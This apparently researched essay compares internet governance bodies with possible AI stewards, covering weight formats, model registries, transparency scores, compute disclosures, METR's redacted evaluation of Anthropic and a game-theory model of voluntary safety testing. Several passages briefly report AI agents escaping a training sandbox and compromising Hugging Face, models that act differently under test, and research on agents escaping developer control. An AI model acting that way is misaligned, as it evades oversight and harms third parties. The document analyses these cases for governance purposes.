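Chris McElroy, a marketing consultant and critic of ICANN, asks in CircleID's *Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance* whether AI needs an "IETF for Weights". He also asks whether technical governance is relevant if the large developers can function without interoperability. It is hard to see what such a body would standardise. A weight is one number in a particular arrangement of calculations, and copying it into a model with a different arrangement would produce nonsense. Even two models with the same design end up with different weights if their training starts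 from different random numbers. A standard could specify the design, but developers compete on design. It could also specify a file format for weights, but several already exist.

Publishing the weights does not create a standard either. Charles Mok, replying to McElroy on CircleID, points out that open-weight models and open standards are unrelated ideas that share the word "open". Other developers do not have to match an open-weight model for their own models to work.

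### What developers already share

The claim that models share nothing is not literally true, because most developers build on common software and many use common file formats and interfaces. In the Lawfare article *Understanding Global AI Governance Through a Three-Layer Framework*, Sabbah and Uziel (2026) list several of these as open parts of a field that proprietary models dominate.

| Convention | What it standardises | Who maintains it | Bearing on capability or safety |
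|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | Building blocks for designing and training neural networks | PyTorch Foundation, under the Linux Foundation | Makes training easier for anyone who uses it |
| TensorFlow | The same | Google, as an open-source project | The same |
| ONNX | A description of a trained network that different programs can run | A Linux Foundation project | Little |
| Safetensors | The layout of a weights file | PyTorch Foundation | Keeps malicious code out of the file |
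| GGUF | The layout of a weights file for ordinary computers | The llama.cpp team, now at Hugging Face | Helps more people run open-weight models |
| Open Responses | The format of requests to a model and of its replies | An open project based on OpenAI's interface | Little |

PyTorch is the most important of these. It started as a software library at Meta and has become a governance centre for much of the open-source software in AI, according to *PyTorch Foundation Adds to Its Portfolio* (2026). The Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project* (2026) says the PyTorch Foundation also looks after DeepSpeed, Ray and vLLM. Programmers use these tools to train models across many machines and run them for large numbers of users.

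Safetensors shows how such a convention comes about. Developers used to share weights in a format called pickle, which can contain instructions as well as numbers, so opening a stranger's model could run a hidden program. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, designed Safetensors as a replacement. A Safetensors file contains only a header of at most 100 megabytes, which describes each block of numbers, followed by the numbers themselves. The format became the default on Hugging Face's site, and tens of thousands of models use it. In April 2026 the company handed the trademark and the code repository to the Linux Foundation, though the format's two main maintainers still lead the work from day to day (Hugging Face, *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation*, 2026).

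This is a small technical steward, and it largely satisfies the four conditions. People who exchange models need a common file format, anyone can inspect this one, no single company owns it, and fewer programs could open a model saved in an obscure alternative. But the format only protects users from malicious code hidden in the file. A model stored in a Safetensors file could still give detailed help with a biological weapon.

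GGUF has a similar following among people who run models at home. The team behind llama.cpp, a program that first let people run a language model on consumer hardware in March 2023, created it. That team joined Hugging Face in February 2026 (Willison, 2026, *ggml.ai joins Hugging Face to ensure the long-term progress of Local AI*). Portability between different kinds of software is less settled. ONNX has pursued it since 2017, but the Object Management Group, a standards consortium, was still inviting proposals for much the same aim, a way to make neural networks portable, in September 2025 (Baudoin, 2025, *Making Neural Networks Portable, and other opportunities for AI standards*).

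APIs, the interfaces through which programs use models, are the closest thing frontier AI has to a protocol. A program has to send the conversation, any standing instructions and a list of tools in the format that the provider expects. OpenAI's older interface, for example, puts standing instructions in the list of messages, whereas Anthropic's has a separate field for them. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants its API format to become the industry standard* explains that programmers therefore have to rewrite code when they change provider. Open Responses is an attempt to end this with a single specification based on OpenAI's current interface. Its website lists twelve backers, including OpenAI, Nvidia and Amazon's cloud business, but not Anthropic or Google.

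These two companies can stay away because the incompatibility is easy to fix. Willison notes in *Open Responses* that many products had already copied OpenAI's older interface without any standards body. He expects OpenRouter, a backer that resells access to other companies' models, to make the new format work with almost every existing model. Such a translator is a small piece of software. The Decoder adds that a common format based on OpenAI's design would suit OpenAI, since its competitors would have to adapt.

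Frontier developers also lose little by departing from the other conventions. Google has trained its Gemini models with its own software, JAX, and customers can't tell the difference. A company that never releases its weights can store them in any format it likes. The shared conventions matter most to people who exchange models with strangers, which the leading closed developers mostly don't do.

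### What a registry could number

The other possible source of authority is the need for unique identifiers. ICANN's chief executive, Kurtis Lindqvist, told AFP in November 2025 that the internet's benefits were possible only because it has uniform identifiers that people can reach from anywhere, SpaceDaily reported. In *What Lessons Can We Learn from the Internet for AI/ML Evolution?*, published in Communications of the ACM, Cerf and Ericsson executive Mallik Tatipamula propose a comparable system for AI, with neutral registries for shared resources such as model identifiers and agent IDs.

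AI models do not obviously need a single registry. If two companies chose the same name for a model, buyers might confuse them, but requests would still reach the right company because each has its own domain name, which the existing root zone keeps unique. For open-weight models, anyone can put the file through a hash function. Identical copies produce the same number, and different files practically never do, so the number can identify the file without a registrar. Domain names do need a registry, because nothing in the letters "ietf.org" determines who should have them.

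A hash cannot show that one model is a lightly altered copy of another, because changing a single weight produces an unrelated number. Outsiders also cannot calculate the hash of a model whose weights are secret. A registry that recorded each model's ancestry would help investigators trace where a harmful model came from, but the developer of that model would have little reason to register it.

Most proposals for model registries have this problem, so they rely on governments. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes national registries that record a frontier model's size and architecture, along with the computing power and data used to train it. The aim is to give governments the kind of information they already have about other high-impact industries. The proposal would require developers to report a qualifying model before releasing it to the public. The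 Carnegie Endowment (2023) published an earlier version of the idea. It set the threshold slightly above GPT-4's abilities, a level that freely downloadable models have long since passed. Carnegie added that registration would separate companies willing to follow a narrow rule from those that deserve closer scrutiny.

The European Union's AI Act requires such a list. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the criteria for "systemic risk", as the Commission's *Article 52* page sets out. The Commission must then publish a list of these models and keep it current, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52*. A developer that failed to notify could face a fine, but its model would still work as before, whereas a top-level domain missing from the DNS root reaches almost nobody, whatever the law requires.

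A registry of incidents is more promising. MITRE, an American non-profit, has kept a numbered list of publicly known software flaws since 1999, so that security teams at different companies can tell whether they are discussing the same flaw. The AI Incident Database already numbers reported harms from AI in a similar way. When a harm is public, outsiders can add an entry without the developer's cooperation. If two databases give the same event different numbers, a table can match them. But the most informative incidents may happen inside a company, where only staff may know of them. A developer that doesn't report them suffers no technical penalty and avoids some embarrassment.

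An agent needs an address so that other agents can contact it, but an ordinary domain name can provide one. Esther Dyson, who chaired ICANN's board from 1998 to 2000, supports a plan for a registry called .agent and advises the group behind it. The registry's customers would have to accept rules on transparency and liability. Dyson calls ICANN itself "pretty laissez-faire", since it mostly leaves each registry to deal with who its registrants are and what they do. Anyone can buy a .org name, although the public associates the domain with charities, and companies around the world use .ai, which belongs to the Caribbean island of Anguilla. She thinks ICANN is useful as a base for a stricter registry. But an agent would work just as well with a .com address, so the owners who most need the rules could avoid them.

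Cloud companies might penalize unregistered models by refusing to run them, or large customers might refuse to buy them. Mark Datysgeld considers this possibility in the comments on McElroy's CircleID article. He writes that the domain name system had a single root that everyone needed, whereas people can copy a set of weights, retrain it and run it themselves. He accepts that governments can put pressure on the supply of chips, on distribution platforms and on official purchasing, but he expects users to find ways around these controls. As evidence, he notes that open models can already do a great deal on a consumer graphics card with 12 to 16 gigabytes of memory.

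His objection is strongest for small models. The largest models need racks of specialised chips, which far fewer companies own, so a developer that rents them would struggle if cloud providers refused to serve it. But Google and some other developers own their data centres, and the rest could switch to a provider that did not check, unless the providers agreed among themselves to check or a government made them. Such a registry would depend on whoever controlled the chips, much as the root depended on the US government before 2016.

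### Proposals for an IETF or ICANN for AI

Tatipamula and Cerf's article is the most direct call for an "IETF for AI". It draws seven lessons from the internet's success, including simple common interfaces, separate layers, resilience to failure and neutral governance. Several of these are design advice that a company could follow alone. A developer that wants its agents to recover from errors, for instance, can add a backup system without consulting its competitors. A common body is needed mainly for the registries and for standards for communication between agents, between models and through APIs. The proposal is therefore narrower than the phrase suggests, because such a body could standardise how AI systems connect without restricting which models developers train.

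*From Firms to Computation* (2025) presents ICANN as a successful example of governing a global technology. It compares ICANN's structure with the principles that the political economist Elinor Ostrom derived from communities that managed fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems without a central authority. ICANN's structure includes defined groups of participants, procedures for making rules together, regular independent reviews, and penalties that range from community pressure to removal of the board. Ostrom's communities also shared a resource that careless members could ruin for everybody. ICANN's root zone is comparable, because one bad entry can mislead people everywhere. Developers of frontier models compete for chips and staff, but they don't share a list or channel.

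Alejandro Pisanty, who also spoke at the 2025 forum, asked why OpenAI, Google and Meta would agree to limit themselves, sit down with customers and potential competitors, and pay to do so. He recalled that domain name companies had joined ICANN's system partly because they feared that the US government would otherwise impose strong competition rules, so ICANN's origins were never purely voluntary. A credible threat of regulation might also persuade AI companies to take part. But the domain name companies also needed the root, and would still have needed it after the threat had passed.

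Wolfgang Kleinwächter is more optimistic about what carries over. He argues in a CircleID article that three elements of the definition of internet governance that UN members adopted in 2005 also suit AI: different groups should take part, they should share in making principles and decisions, and they should deal with technical and political questions together. But he says the early internet's risks were mainly to the technical security of networks, while AI's are larger and political, and AI systems can act with an autonomy that registries and servers never had. He therefore concludes that AI needs binding rules much more than the internet did.

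Kleinwächter may well be right about how to make decisions, but none of his three elements explains why a company would accept a decision it disliked. The internet's bodies could rely on companies' need to connect with the rest of the network. For AI, he proposes regulation, which would give a governing body a different kind of authority from ICANN's.

Mok disagrees and asks whether any sane person wants "one world, one AI". He argues that the internet's founders aspired to a single network, but most users and governments want a choice of models. Governments that worry about a fragmented internet often see a national AI industry as a way to protect their autonomy, language and culture. This is a little unfair as a reply to Tatipamula and Cerf, because many models can share one set of standards, just as many websites share one internet. The argument is stronger when applied to incentives,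 because a country that leaves the common root cuts its citizens off from part of the internet, while a country that builds its own model gives them another option.

### The three-layer comparison

Sabbah and Uziel, who work on AI for the Israeli government, offer a more systematic comparison. They start from a scheme published in 2000 by the legal scholar Yochai Benkler, which divides the internet into three layers. The infrastructure layer consists of cables, routers and data centres. Above it, the logical layer contains the protocols and standards that let systems work together. The IETF and ICANN operate in this layer. The content layer on top covers what people do online.

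In Sabbah and Uziel's version for AI, the infrastructure layer contains chips, data centres and cloud services. The logical layer contains the models, software such as PyTorch, exchange formats such as ONNX, and the newer agent protocols. The top layer, which they call social, contains applications, from hiring tools to image generators, and the people who use them. They observe that a few companies' proprietary models dominate AI's logical layer, whereas the internet's consists of open standards.

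Protocols and models differ in more than ownership. TCP is a specification that any company can implement, whereas a frontier model is a finished product, and a competitor that built an exact equivalent would gain only a share of the sales. Grouping models with protocols therefore makes AI appear to be missing a central body like the IETF. Sabbah and Uziel suggest that foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which applications build, could have their own layer. That layer would have no counterpart on the internet. The logical layer would then contain mostly software libraries, formats and agent protocols, which resemble the internet's standards much more closely, and foundations already maintain several of them.

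Another limit of their scheme, which they acknowledge, is that its layers overlap. Google and Microsoft run cloud services, build models and sell applications, and some companies have arranged their own supplies of nuclear power. Data that people generate in the top layer also becomes training material for the models below. A steward for any one layer would see only part of what a company like Google does. Some internet companies also span several layers, but the internet's protocols still let rivals replace one layer without rebuilding the others.

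### AI as another application

A more radical objection is that AI needs no steward because it is not separate from the rest of computing. Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance at Georgia Tech, argues in *Rethinking AI Governance* (2024) that "AI" is a loose label for applications of computing, which depend on devices, networks, data and software. He writes that the problems people attribute to AI arose earlier with other forms of computing. A later paper of his, *It's Just Distributed Computing*, adds case studies of three uses of large-scale machine learning that date back to the rise of the internet and raised the same policy concerns. On this view, existing institutions already govern much of what is called AI, and a body for "AI governance" would have to govern practically all of computing.

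Huang and Mok, in *An Internet Infrastructure Perspective on AI Service Provision*, found that ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, Copilot and Claude all used ordinary domain names and IP addresses. These competitors, from two rival countries, shared the existing naming and numbering system and needed no new institution to do it. Google, Microsoft and Anthropic had their own address space, while OpenAI and DeepSeek relied on other companies'. DeepSeek, which is Chinese, reached its users through Cloudflare, which is American.

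This dependence could weaken. CircleID's *How the AI Computing Paradigm Is Deconstructing Internet Governance* argues that AI companies are building closed addressing systems that bypass the domain name system and moving their traffic onto private cables. Its author expects the public internet to become little more than the last stretch between these private networks and the user. That would make ICANN less important, but Google doesn't need an agreement with OpenAI to run a private cable between two of its own data centres. Companies might need an agreement if they ran competing directories of agents and an agent in one could not find an agent in another.

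Mueller's argument is less convincing about the models themselves. Existing bodies can ensure that a request reaches Claude or Gemini, but their rules don't govern how capable the model is or whether it will help someone attack a power grid. The continuity he finds with earlier computing does not show that somebody already handles these questions, because perhaps nobody handled them when programs were less capable and the consequences were smaller.

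A representative of W3C, the web's standards body, suggested at the 2025 forum that people focus on where AI and the internet meet. Developers need web pages to train on and online services for their agents to use, so they have some interest in keeping the web healthy. The IETF has taken up part of this work but has struggled to decide how much AI belongs there. An April 2026 Internet-Draft posted to the IETF describes recent meetings as swamped with AI proposals and notes that it has not always been clear where to direct that effort.

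One of the clearer cases is the AI Preferences working group, which the IETF chartered in 2025. Publishers object to developers training AI on their pages without permission or payment. Nottingham (2025), in *IETF setting standards for AI preferences*, explains that the group is writing a standard way for publishers to express what they will allow, while the IETF takes no position on the legal dispute. Publishers share a need for this standard, since each would rather state its wishes once than separately for every company that collects pages. Developers have less reason to adopt it, because a program that ignores a publisher's preference can still read the page. The publisher would then have to block the program or go to court.

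## Can outsiders set standards for models they cannot inspect?

Publishers can often tell from their server logs when a company's program has ignored their preferences, but outsiders see much less of how a frontier developer trains its models. This matters because the IETF's process assumes that anyone can check a proposal.

Suppose an engineer reads an Internet-Draft for a file-transfer protocol and suspects that it will fail on slow connections. She writes a program that follows the draft, runs it against another company's version over a slow connection, and posts the result to the mailing list. The draft's authors and the rest of the working group can repeat her test. Under the rough-consensus rule, they have to answer her objection, however few people share it.

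Anyone with an account can send requests to a frontier model and report a bad answer. But outsiders cannot build a second copy from a description, or tell whether the fault lies in the training data, a later stage of training or a filter the company has placed around the model. The company may also replace the model before anyone repeats the test.

Kim (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Governance Vacuum*, attributes the difference to private ownership of AI's foundations. Kim cites Stanford's AI Index, which found that industry produced nearly 90% of notable models in 2024.

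### What frontier developers publish

When developers release a new model, they usually publish a system card, a document that describes the model's abilities, its risks and the tests that staff ran. They keep most of the underlying material private.

| Item | What outsiders usually get | What the developer usually keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The file, for open-weight models; otherwise only paid access | The weights of the leading closed models |
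| Training data | A general description | The sources, and how staff filtered and mixed them |
| Training recipe | A broad outline | The methods that make training cheaper or more effective |
| Compute | An occasional total or upper limit | The number of chips, the length of the run and the energy used |
| Internal evaluations | Summaries of results | Raw results, staff surveys and the most sensitive tests |
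| Unreleased models | An occasional point on a chart | Nearly everything else |

The most systematic measure of how much AI companies disclose about their models is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton launched in 2023. Its 100 indicators cover how a company builds a model, how the model works and how people use it, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. The best of the ten companies in the first edition scored 54 out of 100.

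*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the latest edition, by Wan, Klyman and colleagues, covers thirteen companies and one leading model from each. Seven companies, including Google, OpenAI and Meta, filed their own reports. The researchers wrote the other six, including those for Anthropic and DeepSeek, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) gives the average score as 40.

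That was 17 points lower than in 2024, but the fall does not purely reflect growing secrecy, because Wan and colleagues added companies and revised the indicators. The scores are a year old and predate some of the disclosures described below.

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, from Stanford CRFM, gave IBM a score of 95, so a company can disclose nearly everything the index covers and stay in business. But IBM does not build frontier models, and it sells mainly to other companies. The four developers that sell mainly to companies earned about five times as many points as the rest for disclosing data, labour and compute. Corporate buyers can demand such details before they sign a contract, which may explain the gap. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large developers, scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid an embarrassingly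 low score but have little reason to lead on transparency.

xAI and Midjourney scored lowest, with 14 each. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* reports that both companies shared nothing about their training data or their models' risks, and concludes that disclosure depends mostly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it.

*MÖVE* (2026), a set of tests for language models in the German public sector, found similar problems when it graded the documentation of 39 models. The average score for compute and energy was 11.5%, and about 85% of the models came with no information on energy use. Only seven had full documentation of how the developer selected and cleaned the training data. Open weights do not fill this gap. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases, and none included the full data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's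 definition requires.

### The training compute that outsiders overestimated

When a developer does not report how much compute it used, outsiders estimate it. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of models, calculates the number of operations either from a model's design and training data or from the hardware used and the training time. Suppose a company trains a model on 50,000 chips for 60 days. Each chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, but in practice runs at 40% of that speed. The total is 50,000 × 60 × 86,400 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵, or about 10²⁶ operations. An outsider who guesses twice as many chips and twice as many days gets four times the true figure.

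On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Public estimates had typically been too high, he wrote (Kaplan, 2026). According to a note that Willison (2025) posted, Anthropic had made a similar disclosure in March 2025, when it contacted a writer to say that Claude Sonnet 3.7 did not count as a 10²⁶ model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

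Vladimir Nesov, an outside estimator, publicly revised his figures in a LessWrong discussion started by *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). He had estimated that the initial training of the Claude Opus 4 series took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, based partly on the profit Anthropic was likely to make when it ran the models for customers. To fit the new information, he changed his assumptions about the precision of the arithmetic, the efficiency of the chips and the amount of training text per weight. He now guessed that training had taken the equivalent of 25,000 chips instead of 50,000. Other combinations of assumptions would also fit Kaplan's figure, so the revised estimate is still loose. Nesov also noted that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more.

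The error matters because compute is one of the few model properties that regulators have tried to use as a threshold. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argued for such thresholds because a developer can estimate the figure before training starts, and a cloud provider can verify it without learning the company's methods. The paper accepted that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A rule with that threshold would have missed most of the Claude models released in 2026.

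backslashN worries that the disclosure also undermines proposed international agreements, which would rely on monitoring large clusters of chips. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the most dangerous capabilities need. The case for verification survives better than the case for the particular threshold. The people who got the number wrong had no access to Anthropic's records, and an inspector with the cloud provider's logs would have had no need to guess.

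### METR's redacted evidence

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, staff from METR, a Californian non-profit that tests frontier models, worked inside Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, held around fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

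METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Its published evidence relies mainly on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark results. Improvement on that index was 1.9 times the earlier rate. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

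METR found other evidence more persuasive than these public figures, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, but it found some of the redacted material hard to describe without revealing it. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) particularly regrets losing the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which would help readers judge whether the acceleration can continue. He also notes that someone looking only at released models could argue that the pace had hardly changed, apart from one jump. The results for Anthropic's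 internal models make that argument much harder to defend.

The public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report also differed. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version put the acceleration at "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but called it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

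Access had helped METR catch mistakes before. When it reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) found that the company's summary of a staff survey had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the report's conclusion but judged the evidence in it inadequate.

Redaction is not always as heavy as it was in November. Earlier in 2026, METR studied the risk of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI escaping their developers' control. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it lists. A likely explanation is that a competitor could learn a lot about how to train a better model from evidence about research speed, but little from evidence about agents escaping control.

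Readers of the November assessment therefore have to trust METR in a way that IETF participants rarely have to trust one another. An engineer who doubted the estimate of two could repeat the public part of the analysis, but she would probably get a range too wide to show whether the estimate was right.

### Which secrets a neutral steward could see

Developers have several reasons for secrecy, and a neutral steward would remove only some of them.

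Commercial advantage is the most obvious reason for developers to withhold information. When OpenAI published figures on how well its models predict text, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that they would give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). *Whose Transparency is it Anyway* (2026) adds intellectual property and legal risk, since a detailed list of training data could help copyright owners sue. A steward that sold no models could read confidential material without publishing it, much as an auditor reads a company's accounts. The developer would still object to publication, and it might worry that one of the steward's employees would later join a rival.

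Theft is a separate problem. Someone who steals a file of weights gets the result of the whole training run. A steward's neutrality would not prevent this, and a steward that collected secrets from every large developer would be a better target than any one of them. Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy warn in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that a body with early access to every company's models would become one of the world's most valuable espionage targets. A steward could reduce the danger by sending its staff to the developers, as METR did, and leaving the weights where they are.

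Publishing some details would also be dangerous, no matter who did it. A full account of the requests that get a model to help with a biological weapon would help someone who wanted such a weapon, and a list of the gaps in a company's monitoring would help an intruder. Any steward would have to keep such findings from the public, so it could not work entirely through open mailing lists.

Anthropic's explanation for its redactions could be read as either commercial or safety-related. Information that speeds up other developers reduces Anthropic's lead. It could also speed up the whole field, when Anthropic's chief executive has called for a slower pace. Outsiders cannot tell how much each concern influenced the redactions. A steward that had seen the material could at least judge whether they went further than safety required, though it could not show the public why.

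### Standards for products with secret designs

Secrecy about a product does not by itself rule out a standard. The software in a Cisco router is proprietary, and the IETF has never needed to see it. RFCs describe what a router must send and accept, and other manufacturers can test that from outside. The IETF needs only the specification and the test to be open.

Design standards prescribe how to build something, performance standards prescribe the result it must achieve in a test, and process standards prescribe the steps its maker must follow and record. Several industries with closely guarded designs rely mostly on performance and process standards.

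The maker of a large airliner, for example, must show that a full load of passengers and crew can get out within 90 seconds using half the exits. In Airbus's 2006 test of the A380, 873 people got out in 78 seconds. The rule leaves most of the cabin's design to the manufacturer.

A drug company must show in controlled trials that a medicine works and is acceptably safe. It can keep much of its manufacturing method from competitors, but regulators see the method and inspect the factory. Many countries also require companies to register trials in a public database, so a failed trial is harder to hide.

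In 2006, five payment card companies founded a council that writes security rules for businesses that handle card numbers. Shops must encrypt card details that they send over public networks, and many must also have an approved company scan their systems for weaknesses every three months, but they do not have to publish their software.

Kim offers genetically modified crops as another precedent. In the 1990s, governments decided which organisms could enter the food supply, how to assess the risks, and who had to demonstrate safety, without trying to build a competing biotechnology industry. Kim thinks AI needs the same approach but will be harder to govern, because even developers do not fully understand what their models can do until they have trained them.

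Such standards also fail when the tester knows too little. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The US aviation regulator had delegated much of the certification to Boeing's own employees, and its officials did not fully understand how Boeing had changed the flight-control software involved in the crashes.

### What AI has and what it lacks

A performance standard for frontier models would need access to the models, measurements that everyone accepts, and testers whom both developers and the public trust, all of which the AI field has to some extent.

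METR's work at Anthropic shows that a company can give outsiders deep access without publishing its methods. But Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy observe that developers grant access at their own discretion, under confidentiality agreements and one release at a time. An aircraft maker, by contrast, cannot choose to skip the evacuation test for a new model. Access limited to finished products would also miss the models that companies use internally before release or never release.

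The state of measurement is worse. Nguyen and her colleagues write that there is no settled science of frontier assessment, that models quickly reach the top scores on benchmarks, that published results often omit their uncertainty, and that a certificate loses its value when the developer changes the model. Even simple quantities lack common units. OpenAI and Anthropic both published their models' pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before its later training, but nobody could compare the levels directly because, as Faisal (2026) notes in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, each company had used its own data and units. Anyone can time an evacuation with a stopwatch, but METR's estimate of acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how its staff did the analysis.

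A model may also behave differently when it can tell a test from ordinary use. Car regulators faced a similar problem when Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect laboratory tests and cut emissions only during them. Researchers at West Virginia University, who had no access to the software, helped expose the scheme by measuring exhaust on the road. Outsiders can similarly test a released chatbot in ordinary use, but not a model that only the developer's staff may use.

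Competent testers are scarce. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy write that the expertise has increasingly moved into private companies. The most detailed outside study of Anthropic's research speed took fewer than three full-time people. A body that had to test every frontier model before release would need many more testers, and it would be recruiting them from the companies it was testing.

Process standards depend less on this unfinished science. A steward could require developers to count training compute in the same way, to report how many people answered a staff survey, and to state which conclusions depend on evidence the public cannot see. METR already follows a rule like the last one. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the company report how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well staff oversee the actions of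 AI agents, and how it divides its compute. Anthropic has published its own figures and plans to let evaluators from several organisations check them. But the definitions are still Anthropic's, and its competitors are free to choose others.

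## Would developers keep to a safety standard nobody enforced?

Safety tests take time, and a competitor can use that time to win customers. Companies might keep to a voluntary testing standard anyway, depending on how much they gain by releasing first and how much they fear an accident.

### Two companies and a three-month test

Suppose two companies each have a new model ready. Each can release it now or spend three months testing it. The market is worth 20. If they release at the same time, each gets 10. If only one tests, its rival reaches customers first and gets 16, leaving 4 for the company that waited.

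An untested model might also cause an accident that hurts both companies through lawsuits, lost customers and harsher laws. Suppose the first untested release lowers each company's expected result by 4, and a second lowers it by only 2 more because one bad accident would already have done much of the damage. Each cell below gives A's result, then B's.

| | B tests | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | 10, 10 | 0, 12 |
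| A skips | 12, 0 | 4, 4 |

If B tests, A gets 10 by testing and 12 by skipping. If B skips, A gets 0 by testing and 4 by skipping. A does better by skipping whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both skip and get 4 when they could have both tested and got 10. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The ten networks that each hoped to benefit from the others' filters were in a similar position. Promising to test does not help, because each company does better by breaking the promise.

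Now suppose both companies fear an accident more, so that the first untested release costs each of them 8. The second still adds 2.

| | B tests | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | 10, 10 | −4, 8 |
| A skips | 8, −4 | 0, 0 |

If A expects B to test, it now prefers to test too, because it gets 10 instead of 8. But if A expects B to skip, it will also skip and get 0 instead of −4. This is a coordination problem, like the choice between messaging protocols, and the companies could end up both testing or both skipping. With these numbers, A should test only if it thinks B is more than two-thirds likely to test. A body with no power to punish could help by giving each company good reason to expect the other to test.

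Being first brings a company 6 in extra business. The first table applies if the company expects to lose less than 6 from the first untested release, and the second applies if it expects to lose more. The expected loss includes only harm that reaches the company, so an accident would barely change it if the victims could never sue or vote for stricter laws, however many of them there were.

### How the companies describe their position

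OpenAI's leaders describe a situation close to the one in the first table. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, its chief executive and president, argue that the industry needs shared rules so that cautious developers are not left behind. They say that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". But they write that they would rather never build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, than build it in a way that gives up human control. A company that held to this regardless of its rivals would wait alone if it had to, and neither table describes such a company.

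OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki wrote in September that no developer had solved alignment (getting models to behave as intended) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, in a passage quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Pachocki wants voluntary commitments to become mandatory standards that auditors, governments or international bodies enforce, according to Mink in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown*. In July, more than 1,200 workers at Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta had asked Washington to help with a plan to slow AI development, Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. People who thought the second table described their situation would need enforcement less, since promises that each side could check would be enough.

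Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is more hopeful that companies will follow a good example. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he accepts that commercial competition drives a race to the bottom but argues that a "Race to the Top" can counteract it. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few recruits have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. In the first table, a reputation worth 3 to any company that tests would be enough to create a coordination problem. If its rival tested, a company would get 13 by testing and 12 by skipping.

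The evidence for this effect is Amodei's account of conversations that outsiders cannot check, and a practice that costs three months of sales may not attract recruits. He does not rely on the effect alone, since the same essay proposes laws requiring risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. His motives are also open to dispute. When he made earlier proposals in June, Axios predicted in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) that critics would accuse Anthropic of seeking strict rules to lock in its dominance.

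The companies' actions so far are weaker evidence than they may appear that developers would keep to an unenforced standard. OpenAI paused some of its frontier work after its agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, and its September pause followed an agent's escape from a training sandbox. In both cases the company had fresh evidence of danger and faults to repair, whereas developers would have to follow a testing standard even when nothing had gone wrong yet.

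A safety standard nobody enforced would have to deal with companies that never agreed to it. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants a pause as soon as possible but shares some of this worry. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so in his view the United States probably needs an agreement with China.

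### A common limit on perplexity

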